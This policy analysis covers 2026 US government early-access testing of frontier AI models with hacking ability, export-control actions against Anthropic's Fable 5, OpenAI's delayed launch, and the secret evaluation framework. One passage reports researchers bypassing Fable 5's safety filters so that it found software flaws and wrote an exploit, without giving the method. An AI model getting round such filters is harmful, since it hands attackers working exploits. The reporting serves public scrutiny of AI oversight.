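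The order does not define trusted partners except by their purpose, which is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but Section 2 suggests who they might be. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. If an electricity company used Larkspur to find a flaw in a widely used control program, the clearinghouse could confirm the flaw, press the supplier for a patch and pass it to other utilities before attackers could use the same model to exploit it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027.

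Section 3(c) rules out a mandatory license, preclearance or permit, but it limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Section 5 leaves every other legal power intact. The administration has used other means, for example when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills.

The NSA applies the label by itself. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Under Section 5, no one has a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not use it to sue over a mistaken label. The label carries no legal duties, but the law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, warns that the classified benchmark may shape later purchasing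 rules or regulation. Koopman's objection applies mainly to models already on sale, because the NSA can hardly measure an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the government would get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too. Public release comes later, and the order sets no date for it and no length for the partner stage. Many accounts instead count the 30 days back from public release. Breaking Defense describes access for "30 days prior to publication", and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* similarly counts back from a model's release.

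Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government four days would be within the framework. The American maximum is about as long as the minimum in the European Union's code of practice, which is 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days.

The difference is easiest to follow on a calendar. In the table, Larkspur, the imaginary model, goes through the process in 2027.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the order provides |
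|---|---|---|
| March 15 | The company asks whether Larkspur is covered | Developers can ask about models in development |
| April 5 | Officials answer yes, without revealing the threshold | They share assessments "as appropriate", with no deadline |
| April 12 | Engineers start using Larkspur inside the company | Nothing |
| May 10 | Government testers get access | Up to 30 days before the partner release |
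| June 9 | An electricity company and a browser maker get access | The company and officials choose partners together |
| July 14 | Anyone can open an account | No set date, and no permission needed |

The government gets Larkspur 65 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, testers would get it on June 14, five days after the electricity company.

Someone also has to run the benchmark on Larkspur before April 5, but the order provides for access only to models that are already covered. Either the company lends the government the model earlier, and officials have it for more than 30 days in total, or officials rely on the company's own scores. The order also doesn't address developers that skip the partner stage. If Larkspur were released directly to the public on July 14, officials and the company would presumably count back from that date, and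 the common reading would be correct in that case.

### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic's Claude Mythos prompted the order. The model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than anyone could fix them, and Anthropic gave a preview to about 150 organizations involved in cyber defense, according to Breaking Defense. The order's partner stage closely resembles what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

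In Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), published on May 4, two unnamed sources described a separate framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One of them said work on it had begun before the alarm over Mythos. Plans for the order appeared to favor the intelligence agencies as testers in their dispute with the Commerce Department, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

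Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. CIO Dive attributes the reversal to pushback from industry. The version Trump signed in private 12 days later shortened the window from 90 days to 30.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the earlier text, called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The pace of the industry partly supports him. Anthropic replaced Claude 3 Sonnet in under four months in 2024, so a 90-day review would have taken up most of the time between models, whereas a 30-day review can overlap with a company's own final checks. His argument is weaker once the partner stage is included, because the order places it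 after the government's 30 days. In the example, Larkspur's maker waits another five weeks. Developers can shorten that stage, but partners would then have time to fix fewer flaws.

### What companies heard in August

The White House has not published the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. On August 3, an unnamed White House official confirmed that the agencies had finished it by the deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff went through it with selected companies the next day.

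People briefed at those meetings told Axios' *Scoop* that, under the framework, a covered model must be closed rather than open-weight, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". These conditions seem to go beyond the order, which mentions only a threshold of hacking ability.

As the state of the art advances, some models that meet a fixed threshold will eventually no longer be state of the art. If a smaller company's closed model matched Larkspur's hacking skill a year later, it would be just as useful to a criminal but might not be state of the art. Axios' sources expect the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Officials would already know about that level of skill from testing Larkspur, but not whether the smaller company's safeguards worked.

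The exclusion of open models is the best-supported detail, since Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reports it. The article covers a Las Vegas speech in which Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world. Exempting open models from any waiting period serves that goal, but it is harder to defend on security grounds because early testing is especially valuable when the company cannot reverse a release. The NSA can test an open model without asking once it is published, but by then attackers can use it too.

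Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same version that customers get, but only after internal use had begun. In Larkspur's case, internal use begins on April 12, four weeks before the government gets access.

Axios' sources also described secure storage, detailed logs of who uses each model, and a review by officials from several agencies. During the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models", but the article doesn't specify whose employees. Limiting access for government employees would be an ordinary precaution against leaks. If the limit applies to the developer's employees, Larkspur's engineers would have to cut back their use of a model they had worked with for a month, and the framework would ask for much more than the order does.

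Accounts conflict on how much the companies knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that those three and Meta had yet to see the details. Neither named a source for this. Both could be true if the companies commented on an early or partial draft. Semafor also reported that the framework was likely to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, companies already working with the Commerce Department's center might notice little change.

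### After the deadline

On August 27, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." That goes well beyond Section 3, which covers only models above the threshold. But Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one for security tests. Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether a developer had given the NSA an unreleased system. He also did not make clear whether the framework was fully operating almost four weeks after its deadline.

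The White House has since turned to other voluntary measures. On September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, and on October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a change of direction from the June order, because it leaves companies to arrange their own checks. The accord doesn't appear to replace Section 3, and a developer could follow both.

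### Setting the standard and applying it

In an October 9, 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA helps write the classified standard and its director then decides which models meet it. No outside expert is positioned to catch a mistake. The NSA might label a model that isn't especially dangerous, wasting the developer's time and officials' effort, or it might pass one that could do serious harm. Liu adds that developers have less reason to volunteer if they can't examine the benchmark or check that the NSA treats their rivals the same way.

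Liu's main remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Universities or nonprofits usually run these centers with government money. The agencies would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to a center, which would test it on isolated computers and keep full logs. For each standard, the center would report whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or could not be placed. The NSA director would still decide, but would base the decision on the center's record. FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, divides the work similarly.

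These centers are independent of AI companies because their contracts restrict outside work. They are less independent of the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, which would sponsor all the centers Liu proposes. Under Liu's plan, the NSA would still help set the threshold. A center could catch a badly run test, but it would be in a weaker position to object that the NSA had set the threshold too low.

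Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time but does not estimate how much. In the example, Larkspur's maker waited three weeks for an answer. Writing a task order, setting up the model at a secure site and preparing a classified report could easily take longer. The company would then have to submit Larkspur in February or early March, while it was still training the model, although officials reportedly prefer models that are nearly finished. Alternatively, the center could work during the 30 days, which would leave the NSA less time for its own tests. Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or starting with a smaller one-year pilot.

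The other remedy is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA and after a period of public comment. Liu wants the criteria to be "function-based", which presumably means an organization would qualify based on what it does, such as running a water system. Early access to the best model is a commercial advantage, and without published rules officials may give it to companies they already know. Liu cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, created in 2021, as a cautionary example. It never published clear criteria for membership, its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and CISA's advisory committee urged it to explain how others could join.

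Public comment would probably take some months, but NIST would have to do it only once, whereas an outside assessor would add time to every model. Liu wanted the criteria in place before officials chose any partners. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* makes a similar but broader complaint, contrasting the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is only partly fair, since a drug regulator can keep a product off the market and the NSA cannot do that under Section 3. It fits the choice of partners better, because the government and the developer together decide who gets something valuable first.

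Liu gives the job to NIST partly because its testing center already has relationships with the leading developers. The center is poorly equipped to take on more work. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also runs it, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its budget is $10 million a year, a third of the lowest first-year figure Liu suggests for the outside assessors.

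## Is access still voluntary if the government can hold back a release?

No law requires an American AI company to get the government's permission before it releases a model, and the June 2026 order rules out such a requirement under the procedure it creates. Yet ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its newest model at the White House's request. Testing was still formally optional, but developers now had reason to worry about the consequences of refusing.

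### Anthropic's 19 days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

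On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees, could access either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

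The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud supplier, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could help make a cyber weapon work. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a lot at stake in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it,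 and officials appear to have published nothing that contradicts it.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes another reason, which one official gave Axios: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. If that was the real motive, a better filter would not have been enough to end the ban.

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce either acted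 against its own testers' view of the safeguards, if they already held it on June 12, or acted before it had their view, if they reached it during the talks that followed.

Anthropic's engineers met officials at Commerce on June 15, and the talks soon became daily. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back on July 1. The controls lasted 18 days and customers were without Fable 5 for 19, so accounts give both figures.

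To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Although the dispute was over a model already on sale, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. It describes these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it is not clear which changes satisfied Commerce. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

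### OpenAI's 13-day wait

OpenAI had been showing the White House its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the Anthropic letter. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

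OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on June 26. Reports differ on how much control officials had over who got access. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the government had to approve each customer first. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent a list of names. In the same post, it objected to making such a process the long-term default.

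The administration gave its "green light" on July 7, a source told Axios, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes. The 13-day wait was well within the 30 days that the June order allows for government access. But the agencies had not yet finished the order's framework or its threshold, so OpenAI had no standard to meet. The limits also applied to American customers, whom export law doesn't cover.

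### When does using a model count as an export?

Export rules normally change through a published proposal and a comment period. BIS can skip that by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a license. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that the Anthropic letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

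A license requirement applies only if there is an export. This ordinarily means sending a controlled item abroad, but the regulations also recognize a *deemed export*, which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. The rules might treat users of Larkspur, the imaginary model from earlier sections, differently from one another.

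| Person and activity | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A company in Singapore receives a copy of Larkspur's weights | Yes, if the weights are a controlled item |
| A Canadian on a work visa handles the weights in the developer's California office | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A lawyer in Toronto types a question into the chat window | Disputed, because the weights stay on the developer's servers |
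| A French student in Ohio types the same question | Disputed, because an answer may not "release" any technology |
| An American in Ohio types the same question | No |

Nearly all of Fable 5's users were in the last three rows. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that calling their use a release is "a considerable stretch". When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user never sees the weights or the code. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to the remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the law already covered remote use.

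Commerce's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If that works well enough, access to the chat window could gradually reveal much of what the weights contain. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule excludes *object code*, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. That comparison favors Anthropic, though less so if distillation turns out to be much easier than reconstructing source code.

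The government could also argue that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. On this reading, which Rozenshtein discusses, a working exploit sent to Toronto might be an export, though ordinary answers would not be. That would justify blocking certain answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs. To justify blocking the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the controlled answers, which the two sides disputed.

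One provision Lutnick cited, section 744.22 of the regulations, covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign person. Even a hospital in Leeds would have needed a license. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether he had followed that statute's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the ban (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for an "is informed" letter.

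Other export and sanctions laws don't fit much better. A Biden administration rule put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts "informational materials", which may include text a model generates.

Even if Commerce is right on every point, export law gives it no power over Americans using a model in the United States. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that checked passports could have kept its domestic service running, so this power is weakest against companies that know who their customers are. Export law also could not have directly justified keeping GPT-5.6 from American businesses.

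### Does any law allow approval before release?

The June order cites no statute that would support a permit system. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would stop any attempt to run one without a plausible legal basis, and that even a Supreme Court majority aligned with Trump would not rush to approve it.

Judges would probably rely on the *major questions doctrine*, which requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to power-plant emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), and deciding which AI models Americans may use would very likely qualify as such a matter. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for releases. The doctrine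 is a less certain obstacle to the Anthropic letter, because Congress gave Commerce broad power over exports and courts tend to defer to the president on national security.

The First Amendment could limit even a law that Congress passed. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people write with a model's help, but not the weights. The closest precedent also involves an export license. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, and the State Department treated it as a munition. A federal court in California held that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed but did not extend the protection to object code, and its opinion never became binding. Appeals courts still disagree about when code counts as speech. Weights look more like object code because nobody can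 read them, so a user who wants to write with a model may have a better claim than the company that owns it.

A rule that requires people to get permission before they speak is a *prior restraint*. Courts are suspicious of such rules but allow some licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide within a short fixed time, that a court rule promptly, and that the censor carry the burden of proof. Mark and Scher expect that a well-designed approval system for AI models could survive a court challenge on similar grounds. Lutnick's letter would have struggled in court, because it applied "until further notice" and offered no hearing.

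No court appears to have ruled on the letter. Anthropic complied while objecting. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers, sued the government on June 23. It had built its product on Fable 5 and called the loss "existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the complaint argues Commerce exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, among other laws. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to step in.

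Legion also faced an obstacle in the export-control statute, which exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies. Challengers generally have to show that an official acted outside the statute or violated the Constitution, so a decision that is merely careless or unfair may stand. A challenge by OpenAI would be even harder to bring because the company agreed to a White House request, and there was no order for a judge to strike down.

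### Licensing in all but name

Critics on the right and left called the result de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, on the day OpenAI's preview opened, complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a license. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one.

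*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, focuses on what happens if a developer and the government still disagree after 30 days. The company can formally go ahead with the release, but it knows that officials could retaliate.

The administration can cite the June order's no-licensing clause, but the clause covers only Section 3, so it doesn't protect other developers from letters like the one Anthropic received. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that any developer tempted to stay outside the June order's process now knows that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. His answer is better evidence for the critics than the timing of OpenAI's decision, because an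 official with the power to restrict models linked that power to the voluntary program.

Other evidence suggests that access is still voluntary. OpenAI waited less than two weeks and criticized the process in public. Meta had not signed a testing agreement by late June and seems to have suffered no penalty, although officials may have considered its models less dangerous. Whether the government really needs a developer's consent depends on what would happen if the developer released a model as capable as Mythos after officials asked it to wait. The closest case is Anthropic's Fable 5, if Sacks is right that the company refused to withdraw it. Anthropic lost the model within days of releasing it.

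Some writers think the government already has all the power it needs. A month before the June order, Loesel (2026) wrote in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that companies could give CAISI a few weeks' notice of their most capable models without any new law. CAISI's agreements since 2024 show that he is right about testing, since a company can always agree to let someone examine its model.

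Loesel doesn't want officials to have the power to hold back a release. He warns that China's rules for generative AI began as security checks and registration and became a system in which regulators withhold approval until a model's politics satisfy them. But under his preferred arrangement, if government testers find something alarming and the company releases the model anyway, officials can only accept the release or try to stretch another law to cover it, as the Commerce Department did with export law in June.

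### What a lawful version would need

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have a legal power of this kind. In an essay quoted by Rozenshtein, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Turning that proposal into law would require settling at least four issues.

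Congress would have to name an agency and give it authority over model releases themselves. The rule would then apply equally to users in the United States and abroad, and no one would need to argue about whether a release counts as an export.

Developers need to know what they are being tested for, even if the test questions stay secret. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. Each method would be scored on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, since much weaker models could do the same. But companies that write such a scale have an interest in low scores, so a regulator would want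 its own version.

The June order sets no deadline for officials to decide anything. American merger law is stricter. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information, which extends the wait, or persuade a court to block the deal. Under a similar rule in the Larkspur case, officials who received the model on May 10 would have until June 9 to object, and silence would count as permission. But a small, overworked testing body might run out of time, and a dangerous model would then be released by default. A longer period might be justified for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

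**Judicial review.** A judge would need to see the government's evidence, in a closed session if it is classified. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president, whichever legal power he uses. If the rules covered only some powers, officials who found the new procedure inconvenient could avoid it by sending another export letter.

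None of this would have been fast enough to address Fable 5's flaw, which was discovered three days after release. The Center accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. A statute could allow an immediate hold for ten days, after which the government would have to convince a judge. Under such a statute, Commerce could still have acted on June 12, but by June 22 it would have had to defend its evidence against Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same.

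Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could respond by leaving the technical details to an agency that can revise them quickly, but the more it leaves open, the more easily a court could find that the agency claimed a power Congress never clearly gave it. A workable statute would probably set the agency's powers, its deadlines and the process for court review, and let the agency update the tests.

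By late summer, members of Congress had introduced at least two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center calls early attempts. On October 13, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, reported that the administration still had not published its framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments.

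## Does early access improve public oversight?

Early access lets the government learn about a model, but it improves public oversight only if the government can act on what it learns and the public, Congress or a court can check what it did. Suppose government testers find in May that Larkspur, the imaginary model from earlier sections, can break into hospital computers, and its maker delays the July release by two weeks. The public sees only the delay and can't tell whether officials caught a real danger, overreacted or favored a rival company.

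### Findings that changed a release

Government testers learned useful things from testing Claude, o1 and Astra, but examples of releases that changed as a result are much harder to find.

Some of the best evidence concerns the British testers at UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found. A developer that learns of a weakness before launch has an obvious reason to fix it, but often only the developer can confirm the fix. Although CAISI, the American testing center, tested the safeguards on Anthropic's models, neither report credits it with a finding. It may have found nothing new, or its findings may have stayed private.

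American officials have had more effect on releases, but their own testers seem to have played little part. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 began with a finding by Amazon, not CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but that its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

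GPT-5.6 is the closest case of early access leading to action before release. OpenAI's chief executive said the company made many changes while it waited, but officials appear to have published no test result explaining why they asked for a limited launch. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but she reports no finding or change that followed.

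The British institute's result for Astra on simulated supply-chain attacks is public, but it is unclear whether it led OpenAI to change anything before release, and the institute cannot stop a release. American officials are known to have interfered with two models, but the evidence they acted on is not public. No public case appears to show both what the testers found and what difference it made.

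### The unpublished framework

Officials showed selected companies the new testing framework on August 4, 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details. The White House declined to comment. The June order classifies the hacking benchmark but doesn't require officials to publish or withhold the rest of the framework. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

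The government gave its detailed reasons in a lawsuit brought by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power. The group requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1, it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's case. Allen supports rigorous government testing of frontier models, but he objects that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight.

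In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's letter and index, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
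|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

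These grounds are not equally convincing. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information. If company staff without security clearances read the full framework on August 4, the claim that it is classified looks weak. If they saw a shortened version, the government already has a version it is willing to show outsiders. The protection for internal deliberations normally covers drafts and advice rather than finished policy, and the White House had confirmed that the framework was finished. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover more than drafts and advice.

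Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies how much of each document was secret and which parts. The government replied that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. A judge can read the documents in private to test that claim, but judges usually defer to agencies on national security. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

In its index, the government cites the May 24 draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. President Trump signed the order nine days later. Either the four offices hold no later document setting out their authority, or the search missed it.

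News reports in June left unclear whether officials approved OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6 or only received a list of them. The messages about partners suggest that officials approved them, although the index doesn't name the companies. According to the index, the messages identify partners "cleared" for access before release, and officials drew the names from customer lists that companies had submitted. The earliest message dates from June 25, the day before OpenAI opened its limited preview and five weeks before the date on the framework, so this process began before there were written rules for it.

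### Questions from Congress

The bipartisan House letter of June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the action against Anthropic, and for the names of the people who prepared them. Kessler, the export-control chief, later testified that the analysis came from CAISI, but nobody outside the government could compare his testimony with the center's results because officials had published none.

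Five Democratic senators wrote on August 3 to ask how the administration decides when to limit access to a model. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary" within 30 days. Much of their argument was commercial. They wrote that customers who fear losing an American model overnight may switch to Chinese ones. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which other civil-society groups also signed, argued that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government.

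Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covers the whole department, so the lack of formal replies is not limited to AI testing. As a member of the minority, she can do little to get answers beyond repeating her requests.

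Democrats won the November elections, and Lofgren is in line to lead the committee from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. As the committee's majority, Democrats will then be able to subpoena documents. Lofgren named AI as one of three priorities for legislation, but she also has cuts to federal science to investigate, and she has not said publicly whether she will demand CAISI's test results.

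### The testing center goes quiet

In June 2026, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The same sources said White House officials had ordered the removal of the center's May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI while they were completing the order. Commerce had not explained the removal. CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies.

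It is unclear whether CAISI stopped publishing entirely. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department why the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) refers to the center's "latest" work, which suggests that some evaluations were still being published without those findings. By November 8, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the center, now called CAISSI, as having stopped publishing its research. Officials had tied the pause to work due by August, but it had continued for three months after that.

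The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets. Transformer puts it at $15 million this year, including half of a $10 million federal loan that the center can spend over two years, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times the staff. A bill that the House Science Committee considered in June would raise the center's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law.

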